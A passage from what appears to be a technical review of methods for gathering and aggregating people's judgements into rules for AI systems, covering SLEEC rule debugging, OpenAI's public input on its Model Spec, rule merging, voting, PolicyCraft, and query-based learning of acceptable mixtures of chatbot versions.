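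A situation that reveals a conflict between rules is also a good case to show a user. If one rule requires the assistant to refuse employers without agreement and another requires it to help rescuers find an injured person, the assistant will break one of them in the ambulance case whatever it does. The solver can find this case, but only the user's verdict shows which rule needs the exception.

The assistant should also be careful about deleting redundant rules. If it learns not to send anyone's location at night, its older rule against sending minors' locations at night becomes redundant. But if it deletes the older rule and the user later relaxes the general one, minors lose their protection too. The assistant should at least keep the verdicts that led to the older rule.

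In a preliminary study, eight people from fields such as law, medicine, philosophy and engineering wrote 233 SLEEC rules, and an earlier version of the tool helped find 40 faults. The participants struggled with the notation because the tool didn't point out typos, undefined events or the wrong type of data, so they often had to guess what was wrong. They also found its explanations of faults hard to use. For each moment in a problematic situation, the tool listed every value the system could measure, though few mattered. When the rules failed to prevent undesirable behaviour, it didn't show which rules dealt with related events.

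Kolyakov and colleagues removed the irrelevant values, added a list of related rules and added autocomplete to the editor. All four people who tried both versions resolved faults faster with the new one, though they worked on different examples with each version. The list helped when it was short, but with more than four entries it was little better than reading all the rules.

*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a conventional checker to find faults in rules written in the same language, and a language model to explain them. In its example, one rule requires a robot to call for help within two minutes of a fall, while another forbids the call if the emergency is minor. The checker reports the conflict as a bare sequence of events, measurements and clock ticks. The language model receives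 this sequence, the rules and a description of the robot, then explains the conflict in ordinary words and suggests two repairs.

Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried the system, SLEEC-LLM. With the language model, each group resolved all four faults in its set of rules, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in 25. Without it, each resolved only two before the 25-minute limit. Participants liked the explanations, but some suggested repairs contained errors in the notation. Two groups are too few to show how large the benefit is. Kleijwegt and colleagues measured whether the faults disappeared, which doesn't show that the repaired rules were right. Deleting either of two conflicting rules removes the conflict, even if the user wanted to keep both and add an exception.

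### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI used people's judgements of concrete responses to look for faults in its Model Spec, a much larger set of rules for how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people who could read English took part, living in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Without reading the Spec, each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. The requests concerned matters on which people's values differ, such as politics, fairness and when to express uncertainty.

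To compare the rankings with the written rules, OpenAI gave the Spec to a reasoning model and had it rank the same responses. Participants agreed with this Model Spec Ranker about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

When participants disagree with the ranker, a rule is not necessarily wrong, because the ranker may have misread a vague passage. OpenAI had also trained the ranker on human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants' than the written rules alone would have. Participants only ranked the four responses, so they may have found all of them acceptable, or none.

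OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the automated method missed this preference. However, a researcher can't read the answers of a much larger group.

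Participants' reasons can help identify which part of a rule needs changing. In the same study, people rated criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10 and could add their own. On whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, for instance, they wanted arguments on both sides and evidence from trials. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later used these criteria to score new responses. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The criteria therefore help predict people's preferences but leave much of an individual's judgement unexplained.

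OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt. They distinguished clarifications, which express an existing principle better, from changes to the principles themselves. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the wording of one clarification. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content", where "general" could describe the topic or the audience. The new version allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", even if it concerns a particular politician, party or campaign. It still bans exploiting the characteristics of an individual or group for manipulation.

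Many participants favoured allowing more political content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale individualised targeting. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. This fitted OpenAI's existing intentions, but the company postponed it because it wanted more research and safeguards first.

A good reason not to let such rankings rewrite the rules automatically is that a person judging one political message can say whether it seems helpful, but can't see what would happen if a campaign sent a million different versions. But OpenAI's reviewers also decided which proposals to adopt, so participants had influence over the rules but no control over them.

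OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether the new wording expresses what they meant. It acknowledges that finding out would require asking people about the proposed change and its effects on the models' behaviour. It could have done part of this by showing participants responses that the old wording forbade and the new wording allows.

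## Merging the rules of people who disagree

Unlike OpenAI, a household has no reviewers to decide whose wishes enter the rules. If the user and her father disagree about whether a message is acceptable, the home assistant needs a way to merge their rules, and the right way depends on why they disagree.

Suppose the father thinks it is acceptable for the assistant to tell the sister's employer where she is, and the user disagrees. They may be assuming different facts, such as whether the sister has agreed. The assistant can test this by specifying whether she has agreed and asking both of them again. If their verdicts now match, they didn't disagree about the rule. They may still disagree about a fact, such as whether the employer will pass the address on, and somebody then has to check it.

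If the facts don't explain the disagreement, one person may be applying a general rule while the other has an exception in mind. For example, the user may refuse employers on principle while her father is thinking of the accident between the building sites. The assistant can describe the accident to her and ask whether the message would then be acceptable. If she says yes, her rule lacked an exception, and the assistant can repair it as it would any one person's rules. If both have judged the same full description, still disagree, and can't name a detail that would change their verdict, they have a true conflict.

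### Letting the more specific rule win

*Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions* (Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues, 2022) presents an automatic method for resolving conflicts between one person's general rule and another's exception. The method takes a set of rules from each stakeholder and assumes that everyone is open to exceptions to these rules.

In one example, a police robot in a supermarket notices a child smoking in a no-smoking area. One stakeholder's rule says to call the police about any illegal activity. Another's says to call the parents if a child does something illegal. The stakeholders agree that the robot shouldn't make both calls, since the police would have to call the parents anyway. The method follows the legal principle *lex specialis derogat legi generali*, under which a specific law takes precedence over a general one. It keeps the rule about children and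 changes the other to "if an adult does something illegal, call the police".

The stakeholders also share background knowledge, a list of things that exclude each other, such as being a child and being an adult, or calling the police and calling the parents. Ozaki and colleagues use this list to define two kinds of trouble:

- **Incoherence:** the conditions of one rule, with whatever follows from them, also trigger another rule whose result excludes the first rule's result. The two rules about the smoking child are incoherent. (A set also counts as incoherent if one of its rules follows from the others.)
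- **Conflict:** the rules are incoherent, and no added condition can separate them. If one stakeholder wants the robot to call the police about any illegal activity and another wants it to call the parents about any illegal activity, neither rule has an extra condition that the other could exclude.

A common ground is a merged set of rules that meets six requirements:

1. It is coherent.
2. If the stakeholders' rules were already coherent together, it is equivalent to all of them combined.
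3. It never requires the opposite of a stakeholder's rule in every situation that the rule covers.
4. Each of its rules follows from a single rule that some stakeholder put forward.
5. Every stakeholder's rule survives, at least in a weaker form.
6. It adds no conditions that have nothing to do with the disagreement. The robot may not end up calling the police only when its battery is low.

The algorithm combines all the rules and looks for conflicts between a specific rule and a more general one. It starts with conflicts that don't depend on another rule it still has to change. It then adds a condition to the general rule so that it no longer applies where the specific one does. If several conditions would work, such as "adult" and "teenager", it writes a version of the general rule for each. It repeats this until the rules are coherent.

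Ozaki and colleagues prove that this always produces a common ground under three conditions: no rule follows from the others, the rules do not conflict, and no chain of rules leads from a rule's result back to its own conditions. The running time then grows at most with the fourth power of the combined size of the rules and the background knowledge. If any condition fails, a common ground may not exist.

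### Where the merged rules still go wrong

A merged set can meet all six requirements and still give the assistant contradictory instructions. Suppose that the household has three rules:

- The user: if an employer asks, refuse.
- Her father: if an employer asks and there is an emergency, send the location.
- Her sister: if an employer asks and the person has agreed, send the location.

The obvious merger is to refuse employers only when there is neither an emergency nor an agreement, but the algorithm stops after adding "and there is no emergency" to the user's rule. If an employer then asks about someone who has agreed, and there is no emergency, one rule requires the assistant to refuse and another requires it to send. The definition of coherence doesn't exclude this conflict, because neither rule's conditions alone trigger the other rule. The paper uses an example with the same structure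 to show that a set of rules can have more than one common ground. It suggests including all the possible versions, but this wouldn't remove the contradiction. A solver like the one Kolyakov and colleagues use could find the situation in which both rules apply.

The order in which rules arrive can matter too. The police example has a third rule, to call the police if the child is unsupervised. This rule follows from the general rule about illegal activity, so it is redundant if all three arrive together. Ozaki and colleagues propose removing redundant rules before merging, but the robot would then call the parents of an unsupervised child. If the robot merged the first two rules before receiving the third, the third would no longer be redundant, and the rule about parents would apply only to supervised children.

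The method merges rules that people have already written, without asking anyone about specific cases. Membership queries could plausibly help find and check exceptions, though Ozaki and colleagues did not test this. To find exceptions, the assistant could show each person cases decided by someone else's rule and treat a rejection as a sign of a missing exception. To check an exception, it could describe a case in which both rules apply and ask the person whose more general rule would be overridden. In the supermarket example, it would ask the first stakeholder whether calling only the parents would be acceptable. A yes would confirm the exception, while a no would show that the stakeholders have a true conflict, which the logic had treated as an exception because one rule named more conditions.

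Such questions would also help with a limit that Ozaki and colleagues acknowledge, that people don't think of exceptions ahead of time. When rules conflict, the paper recommends asking stakeholders whether they have overlooked an exception, and a concrete case gives them something to consider.

### A majority rule that nobody holds

The assistant could also let the household vote on each case instead of merging their rules. Suppose the user forbids every message to an employer, her father forbids every message at night, and her sister forbids every message with an exact address. None of them objects to anything else.

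| Features present | User | Father | Sister | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | No | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
| Employer, night | No | No | Yes | Unacceptable |
| Employer, exact address | No | Yes | No | Unacceptable |
| Night, exact address | Yes | No | No | Unacceptable |
| All three | No | No | No | Unacceptable |

The majority forbids a message when at least two of the three features are present. Nobody in the household holds this rule, and expressing it takes three prohibitions that each name two features. If the assistant considered only single prohibitions and learned from the majority's verdicts, its version space would end up empty, even though all three people had answered correctly and the assistant could express each person's rule.

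The household gets a different result if it votes on the rules. Two of the three reject the rule against messages to employers, two reject the rule against messages at night, and two reject the rule against exact addresses. With no rules left, every message is acceptable. But when the three vote on telling an employer at night where someone is, they reject the message by two to one, even though they have rejected every rule that would forbid it.

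Researchers in judgment aggregation, the study of how groups can combine yes-or-no judgments on connected questions, call this pattern the discursive dilemma. Majority voting gives a clear verdict on every case, so the problem appears only when someone asks for the rule behind the verdicts. If the employer asks why the assistant refused, the assistant can't give him a reason that a majority of the household would support.

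### Learning before the vote, or after it

Nobody can vote on every case in advance, so a system has to predict some of the votes. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) learns a model of each voter and combines the models. It uses 18 million choices made by 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare.

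Each person's model gives a weight to every feature of an outcome, such as the number of children among the dead or whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. If β is a person's list of weights, the probability that she chooses outcome x over outcome z is

P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z)),

where Φ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The system averages the weights over all voters and picks the outcome with the highest average score. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that most familiar voting rules would accept this outcome as a winner if the voters' preferences were distributed as the averaged model predicts. The choice of voting rule therefore hardly matters, but it stops mattering only because the averaging has already settled most of the disagreement.

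To see how much the averaging loses, they compared its choices with a vote by the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of tests with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures measure how well the average matches the separate models, but not how well those models represent the people, who had each made only about 14 choices. In simulations, models learned from 30 choices per voter led to the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time, rising to 92.4 per cent with 100 choices. In a related project at a food charity in Pittsburgh, a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff answered questions, many of them as many as 100. The models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy.

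Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion to guide public policy*, reverse the order by taking the vote before any learning. Experts first decide which features may count. The public then judges dilemmas built from those features, and the majority view decides each one. From these decisions, a program extracts a general principle that people can read, using inductive logic programming, the technique Corapi and colleagues used to repair rules. In the paper's illustration, a care robot whose patient refuses medication should notify the doctor if accepting the refusal would cause any harm, or if the patient would lose a substantial benefit.

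Awad and colleagues tried this on 16 Moral Machine dilemmas with about 1,200 respondents. In all 16, the majority spared whoever was crossing legally, even when this meant saving one person instead of two. That rule fits every verdict, but the principle the program extracted also includes conditions about how many men and women each option spares. Many different principles fit the same 16 verdicts, and the one the program picks will decide cases nobody voted on. The experts who choose the features can keep sex out of the principle by leaving it out of the features, which gives them a lot of power. Awad and colleagues concede that the choice of features can be debatable and is often biased.

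Both projects learned from comparisons. Their methods could also work with verdicts on single cases, but each person's model would then need a cut-off as well as weights. In the household above, averaging three such models with equal weights and equal cut-offs gives the same two-feature rule as the vote.

### Discussing cases before voting

Voting takes people's verdicts as they are, but some disagreement may disappear once people hear each other's reasons. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where a group drafts its rules by discussing cases. Anyone can add a case to a draft rule. A label shows whether the rule's current wording allows the case, forbids it or is ambiguous. Each member then votes on whether the case should be allowed, regardless of the current wording.

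Keeping the label separate from the vote helps the group find the source of a disagreement. Suppose the household's draft forbids messages to employers except in an emergency, and someone adds a case about a flooded basement. If the user and her father would both accept the message but label the case differently, they disagree about the word "emergency". If they agree on the label but vote differently, they disagree about what should happen. When the label contradicts the majority's vote, the site warns that the rule may need editing. If most people are unsure, the site shows no warning, because they need to discuss the case first. Members see the other votes only after casting their own.

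Kuo and colleagues tested the site in two university classes that were writing rules for the use of generative AI in coursework. They divided the 68 students at random, so that in each class one group used the full site and the other a version without the features for cases. Students in the simpler version could still bring up cases in discussion. After three days, each group voted on its own rules:

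| | Class 1, without case features | Class 1, full site | Class 2, without case features | Class 2, full site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Rules proposed | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Rules with majority support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |
| Division in the votes (0 = unanimous, 1 = even split) | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Students on the full site also found it easier to understand why others agreed or disagreed. About a third of their edits and new rules responded to a case someone else had shared, compared with a fifth in the other groups. For example, one rule allowed students to brainstorm with AI only if the ideas were ultimately their own. A student added a case that the rule forbade but that she thought was acceptable, and others voted that it was acceptable too. Someone then rewrote the rule, and the new version later won majority support.

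In the second class, the percentages make the difference look larger than it was, since the two groups ended up with eight and seven supported rules. The full site mostly prevented unpopular proposals. There were only four groups, and students in the same group influenced each other, so one persuasive student could have shifted a whole group's results. The instructors were also among the paper's authors. Outside raters found no significant difference in quality. Some preferred the full site's rules because they made clear what was allowed, while others thought them too long to keep track of. PolicyPad, the later system by Feng and colleagues, applies the same idea to rules for language models, using the model's own responses as the cases.

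### What a minority keeps

How a method treats a minority depends partly on whether the same people always lose. In the household of three, each person is outvoted on some messages and wins on others. If the user and her father had identical rules, they would win every vote, and the sister's rules would never change the result.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, work out what a permanent minority keeps when a system averages weights as Noothigattu and colleagues do. They assume two groups, each with identical members, and comparisons that are spread evenly over all possible directions. Each group's weights can then be drawn as an arrow. If the angle between the arrows is ω, the groups disagree on a share ω/180° of all comparisons. The averaged arrow lies between the two, at an angle φ from the majority's, where

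tan φ = α · sin ω / (1 − α + α · cos ω)

and α is the minority's share of the population. The minority gets its way in a share φ/ω of the disputed cases.

This share is always smaller than α, and it shrinks as the groups disagree more, so averaging gives less protection to a minority whose views are further from the majority's. A minority of 30 per cent wins 26 per cent of the disputes if the groups agree on half of all comparisons, but only 13 per cent if they agree on one in six.

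These figures assume honest reports. Feffer and colleagues show that whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average equals its true preferences. Whenever the two groups' reports are stable, meaning that neither group would gain by changing its own, the majority wins every dispute. No stable pair of reports exists if the groups are nearly equal in size and almost completely opposed. They also consider taking the median of each weight, which removes any one person's incentive to lie but gives the majority every dispute even when everyone is honest. Following the rules of one person chosen at random would give the minority its proportional share on average and give nobody a reason to lie, though a single draw may seem a poor way to settle something important.

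| Method | Disputes won by a minority of 30 per cent |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each case | None |
| Average of the weights, honest reports | 13 to 26 per cent in the two examples |
| Average of the weights, strategic reports | None, if the reports are stable |
| Median of each weight | None |
| One person's rules, chosen at random | 30 per cent on average |

Ozaki and colleagues' method ignores how many people hold each rule, so one person's exception can override a general rule that everyone else holds. This protects minorities, but it also rewards people for writing narrow rules. Suppose the user forbids messages to employers, and her father submits six rules for sending them, one for each day from Monday to Saturday. The algorithm narrows her rule to Sundays. The merged rules still meet all six requirements, because they keep a weaker form of her rule. If he had added a seventh rule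 for Sundays, the rules would have conflicted and the algorithm would have returned nothing. A membership query would expose the problem, since the user would answer that a message on a Monday is unacceptable too.

On PolicyCraft, a minority can explain its votes, add cases and rewrite the rules. But the warnings point towards the majority's verdict, and a vote decides which rules are kept, so the minority has to persuade others. The sister might well persuade the rest of her household, but if she fails, all these methods still count her as one voice among three, even when the message would reveal her own location.

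## Choosing one outcome for people with different standards

People who can't agree on a rule may still accept the same outcome. In the household where one person forbids messages to employers, another forbids messages at night and the third forbids exact addresses, all three would let the assistant tell a friend during the day which district someone is in. If the assistant only has to decide what to do now, it can look for an outcome like this without merging the rules.

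Allowing mixtures, which are random choices among several options with stated probabilities, gives more outcomes to choose from. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) gives the example of a developer with two versions of a chatbot. The strict version gives a harmful reply to 0.2 per cent of risky prompts but refuses 12 per cent of harmless requests. The lenient version gives a harmful reply to 1 per cent of risky prompts and refuses 2 per cent of harmless requests. A safety team accepts at most 0.5 per cent harmful replies, which rules out the lenient version, and a hospital accepts at most 9 per cent needless refusals, which rules out the strict one.

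The developer can instead send each conversation to a version picked at random, as companies already do when they compare two versions of a product. If a share s of the conversations goes to the strict version, the average rates in per cent are

harmful replies: 0.2s + 1(1 − s) = 1 − 0.8s,

needless refusals: 12s + 2(1 − s) = 2 + 10s.

The first stays within 0.5 if s is at least 62.5 per cent, and the second stays within 9 if s is at most 70 per cent. Any share in this range satisfies both stakeholders, even if they disagree about how many refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harmful reply.

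### Finding a mixture from yes-or-no answers

To do this calculation, the developer must know the rates and the limits. But a hospital may keep its test data private, and a safety team may find it hard to express its limit as a number. Both can still say whether a proposed mixture is acceptable, and asking them is a membership query about that mixture. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) shows how to use the answers to find a mixture that everyone accepts or prove that none exists.

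They assume that each stakeholder has a score for every option and accepts a mixture if its average score is high enough. With m options, stakeholder i accepts the mixture x when

x₁ · uᵢ(1) + x₂ · uᵢ(2) + … + xₘ · uᵢ(m) ≥ τᵢ,

where xⱼ is the probability of option j, uᵢ(j) is the stakeholder's score for it and τᵢ is the stakeholder's threshold. The developer sees neither the scores nor the threshold. With two options, a stakeholder's verdict changes at most once as s increases, and the developer can find that point by repeated halving. For the safety team, the search starts like this:

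| Share sent to the strict version | Safety team's verdict | Where the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | |
| 0% | No | Between 0 and 100% |
| 50% | No | Between 50 and 100% |
| 75% | Yes | Between 50 and 75% |
| 62.5% | Yes | Between 50 and 62.5% |
| 56.25% | No | Between 56.25 and 62.5% |

Four more questions narrow the range to 62.1–62.5 per cent. To get an exact answer, Choo and colleagues assume that all scores and thresholds are multiples of a known number ε. Here, the harm rates and the limit are all whole tenths of a percentage point, so the change must come at a fraction whose denominator is at most ten. The only such fraction in the remaining range is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent, so ten questions are enough to find the safety team's exact boundary.

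Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Suppose one stakeholder accepts every share of at least t and another accepts every share of at most t. Only t satisfies both, and if t can be any number, no finite number of yes-or-no answers is guaranteed to identify it.

With three options, the possible mixtures form a triangle, and each stakeholder accepts those on one side of a straight line. The system finds two points on the line by halving along the triangle's edges. With m options it usually needs m − 1 such points, and the total number of questions for one stakeholder is at most

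m + (m − 1) · log₂(2/ε²),

with the logarithm rounded up. For ten options and ε = 1/32, that is 109 questions.

Choo and colleagues reduce the number of questions by learning a stakeholder's boundary only when that stakeholder rejects a proposal. Suppose the developer first proposes sending every conversation to the strict version. The safety team accepts but the hospital refuses, so the developer learns the hospital's boundary with ten questions. It then proposes sending 70 per cent of conversations to the strict version, the largest share the hospital allows. The safety team accepts this too, and the search ends after 13 questions, compared with 20 if the developer had learned both boundaries first.

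With n stakeholders, the number of questions grows as follows:

| Method | Growth in the number of questions |
|---|---|
| Learn every boundary | nm · log(1/ε) |
| Learn a boundary only after a rejection | n² + nm · log(1/ε) in the worst case |
| Learn the boundaries of random groups | nm · log n + min(n, m³ log n) · m · log(1/ε) on average |
| Lower bound for any method that is always right | n − min(n, m) + (min(n, m) − 1) · log(1/ε) in the worst case |

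The n² in the second row arises because the developer takes each new proposal back to everyone whose boundary is still unknown. Waiting for rejections therefore saves nothing if nearly every stakeholder rejects some proposal, but it saves a lot if only a few do. The developer can make this more likely by starting with the stakeholders it expects to be hardest to satisfy.

The third method draws a group of stakeholders at random, learns their boundaries, and finds a mixture that suits the group. It proposes this mixture to all the stakeholders, then doubles the weight of each one who refuses, which makes them more likely to be in the next group. This works because the boundaries of at most m stakeholders are enough to determine the answer, and each time a proposal fails, at least one of these stakeholders has rejected it. When there are far more stakeholders than options, the method learns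 only a small fraction of the boundaries.

The last row grows with n because a stakeholder whom nobody has asked might reject the chosen mixture. Choo and colleagues also prove that even one stakeholder can require a number of questions proportional to m.

### What a proof of impossibility tells the developer

Suppose a regulator also limits harmful replies to 0.3 per cent. This requires 1 − 0.8s ≤ 0.3, so at least 87.5 per cent of conversations must go to the strict version. The hospital allows at most 70 per cent, so no mixture satisfies both. After the regulator rejects the 70 per cent proposal, the procedure locates the regulator's boundary, determines that it is incompatible with the hospital's, and stops after 24 questions.

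The proof rules out every mixture, so the developer should change the options, for example by adding safeguards to one of the versions. If the developer had only tried many mixtures without success, it wouldn't know whether to keep trying. The proof also shows which stakeholders are in conflict. By a theorem in geometry, if no mixture satisfies everyone, there is a group of at most m stakeholders who can't all be satisfied by the same mixture. Here the group is the hospital and the regulator, so no mixture would satisfy everyone even if the safety team relaxed its limit.

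If the developer knows the rates, it can also work out how to solve the problem. Reducing the strict version's refusal rate from 12 to 10 per cent would be just enough, because sending it 87.5 per cent of conversations would then produce an overall refusal rate of 9 per cent. The developer could also give different customers different mixtures. If the regulator's limit applies to the whole service and only the hospital limits refusals, the developer could send the strict version 70 per cent of the hospital's conversations and all of everyone else's. This satisfies all three stakeholders as long as the hospital accounts for no more than about 42 per cent of the risky prompts.

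If none of these changes is possible in time, the developer still has to deploy something. Keeping the current system is also a choice, and somebody may reject that too.

### Minimizing the number who reject

Teh and Goldberg therefore look for a mixture that as few stakeholders as possible reject. In the example, the verdicts depend on the strict share as follows:

| Strict share | Safety team | Hospital | Regulator | Rejections |
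|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 62.5% | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| 62.5 to 70% | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Between 70 and 87.5% | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| 87.5% or more | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |

The developer has to disappoint either the regulator or the hospital, and a compromise disappoints both. Counting rejections doesn't determine which one the developer should disappoint.

A mixture can also satisfy more people than any single option when no outcome is acceptable to everyone. In another of Teh and Goldberg's examples, each of three stakeholders wants a different pair of the first three options to have a combined probability of at least 60 per cent. A fourth stakeholder wants the fourth option to have a probability of at least 30 per cent. Any single option fails to meet at least two stakeholders' standards, but an equal mixture of the first three fails to meet only the fourth stakeholder's.

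Finding the best mixture is easy with two options. Each stakeholder accepts some range of shares for the first option, and the developer picks a share that falls in as many ranges as possible. With any small, fixed number of options, the developer can check every point where enough boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable mixtures meet. But if the number of options can grow, the problem is hard even when the developer knows every stakeholder's scores and threshold.

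To prove this, Teh and Goldberg translate a known hard problem into a choice of mixture. In a network where every junction joins three roads, the task is to put guards at as few junctions as possible so that every road has a guard at one end or both. Suppose that there are q junctions. The translation has one option for each junction and one spare option, and two kinds of stakeholder:

- For each junction, one stakeholder wants its option to have a probability of at least 1/q.
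- For each road, q² stakeholders reject any mixture that gives the options at its two ends more than 1/q together.

Breaking one road's limit causes q² rejections, while a mixture that every junction's stakeholder rejects gets only q rejections from them, so the best mixture stays within every road's limit. At most one end of each road can then have a probability of 1/q. The junctions whose stakeholders reject the mixture therefore include at least one end of every road, and guards at those junctions cover the whole network. The mixture with the fewest rejections gives the smallest number of guards.

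Researchers already knew that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the smallest number of guards, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The same is therefore true of the smallest number of rejections. The proof doesn't rule out an efficient method that always stays within some fixed multiple of the minimum.

### Asking a random sample

Each answer may cost an evaluation run or a human review, so a developer with thousands of customers can't question them all. It can instead draw k stakeholders at random, learn their boundaries, and choose the mixture that the fewest of them reject. Teh and Goldberg prove that with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the number of rejections among all n stakeholders exceeds the minimum by no more than

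8n · √( (m · ln(2ek/m) + ln(8/δ)) / k ).

Since n appears only in front of the square root, the excess as a share of the population doesn't depend on the population's size. A developer with a million customers doesn't need to sample more people than a developer with a thousand to get the same guarantee.

The formula is too conservative to be very useful in practice. With three options and 95 per cent confidence, it requires more than 1.2 million draws to keep extra rejections below 5 per cent of the population. For 120 draws, its limit is more than three extra rejections per stakeholder, so it guarantees nothing.

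Simulated populations gave much better results. Teh and Goldberg generated 20 populations of 500 stakeholders with three options in each of two settings. In both, 85 per cent of the stakeholders accepted a mixture that the researchers had planted, and the rest rejected it. In one setting those who accepted did so with a clear margin, and in the other they only just accepted. These are the average numbers of rejections above the minimum, with the figure that 95 per cent of runs stayed within in brackets:

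| Stakeholders drawn | Clear margins | Narrow margins |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 (96) | 31 (79) |
| 120 | 8 (21) | 7 (17) |
| 480 | 2 (7) | 1 (4) |

With 120 draws, the average number of extra rejections was below 2 per cent of the population. People were drawn with replacement, so even 480 draws left out many of the 500. A faster method, which also penalises mixtures that people only just accept, can handle any number of options. With 120 draws and its wider safety margin, it averaged about 3 extra rejections in populations where people's margins were clear and 46 in those where they were narrow.

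These results depend on choosing people at random. Teh and Goldberg prove that with three or more options, a deterministic method (one that always makes the same choices when it gets the same answers) that questions only K of the n stakeholders can leave n − K more of them unsatisfied than necessary. Suppose everyone it questions accepts any mixture of options 1 and 2 but rejects anything containing another option. If the method then chooses anything except option 1 alone, the others may all accept only option 1. If it chooses option 1 alone, they may all accept only option 2. Either way, a single option would have satisfied everybody, but all n − K people the method never questioned reject its choice.

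Asking the same K people more questions doesn't help, because their answers don't reveal other people's standards. A developer that always consults the same internal teams and large customers is in this position. It may still do well if other customers have similar standards, but that isn't guaranteed. In the simulations, questioning 100 of the 500 stakeholders at random led to an average of about 8 extra rejections, while a deterministic method led to all 400 possible extra rejections on populations built to defeat it.

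Random sampling helps keep the number of satisfied stakeholders high, but it can easily miss a stakeholder who matters for other reasons. If the regulator is one of 500 stakeholders, 120 random draws have only about a 21 per cent chance of including it. A developer should always ask the regulator and use random sampling for customers whose acceptance counts equally.

### How far a mixture misses each limit

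Counting rejections gives a narrow miss the same weight as a large one. For example, the hospital rejects both a strict share of 87.5 per cent, which leads to 10.75 per cent refusals, and one of 100 per cent, which leads to 12 per cent refusals. In their companion paper, *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), Teh and Goldberg minimise the severity of the misses instead of their number.

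Yes-or-no answers don't show how serious a miss is to the stakeholder. If someone's scores and threshold were all ten times as large, every shortfall would be ten times as large too, but none of the answers would change. The researchers therefore measure each miss by the distance between the mixture and the stakeholder's boundary. They combine the distances v₁, …, vₙ into

( (v₁ᵖ + v₂ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p),

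where a stakeholder who accepts the mixture has a distance of zero. If p is 1, this is the average miss. Larger values of p give more weight to the largest misses.

With two options, the distance is proportional to how far the strict share would have to move. In the chatbot example, if p is 1, every share from 70 to 87.5 per cent is equally good, because moving closer to the regulator's limit means moving equally far from the hospital's. If p is 2, the best share is halfway between the two limits, at 78.75 per cent. This share produces 9.875 per cent refusals and 0.37 per cent harmful replies, so both the hospital and the regulator reject the result. Minimizing the number of rejections would never lead to this mixture.

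The two misses count as equally severe because both boundaries are equally far away, even though the harmful replies exceed the regulator's limit by 23 per cent and the refusals exceed the hospital's by only 10 per cent. A patient who gets a dangerous answer may also suffer more than one whose question goes unanswered. The distance doesn't reflect any of this, and to learn how severe each miss is, the developer would need to ask about more than whether outcomes are acceptable.

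Sometimes the answers don't even determine the distance. Suppose there are three versions and a customer accepts only the strict one, which just meets her threshold. She rejects every mixture containing either of the others, so her answers can't show which of the two falls further below it. Teh and Goldberg assume the largest distance that fits her answers. They prove that if a share b of stakeholders is like her, the result is worse than the best possible by at most √2 · b^(1/p). In the worst case, no method can guarantee a loss below about 1/24 of that bound, however many questions it asks.

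Once the developer knows the boundaries, minimizing the distances is much easier than minimizing the number of rejections, because a series of small improvements to a mixture can't get stuck before reaching the best one. Most of the effort goes into asking the questions. In one experiment with 1,000 simulated stakeholders and ten options, the researchers could ask 3,200 questions in total, and learning one person's boundary exactly took 109. When the population was made up of conflicting groups, the best plan they tested was to ask 80 people 40 questions each. The loss was about six times as large when they learned five people's boundaries exactly, and also when they asked 320 people ten questions each. In a variant with less extreme thresholds, asking 320 people worked as well as asking 80.

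Neither way of counting suits a requirement that must always hold. The average distance can be small even when an outcome falls slightly short of many people's standards. Teh and Goldberg recommend imposing absolute safety requirements as constraints before trading off anything else. If the regulator's limit is such a requirement, the developer can consider only shares of at least 87.5 per cent. Of these, 87.5 per cent is best for the hospital, although it still produces more refusals than the hospital wants.

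### Average standards and exact answers

All these methods assume that a stakeholder judges a mixture by its average score. This is exactly right for a limit on an average rate, because the rate of a mixture is the weighted average of the rates of its parts. The assumption also allows for some attitudes to risk, since someone who thinks ten harmful replies are more than ten times as bad as one can reflect that in the scores for each version.

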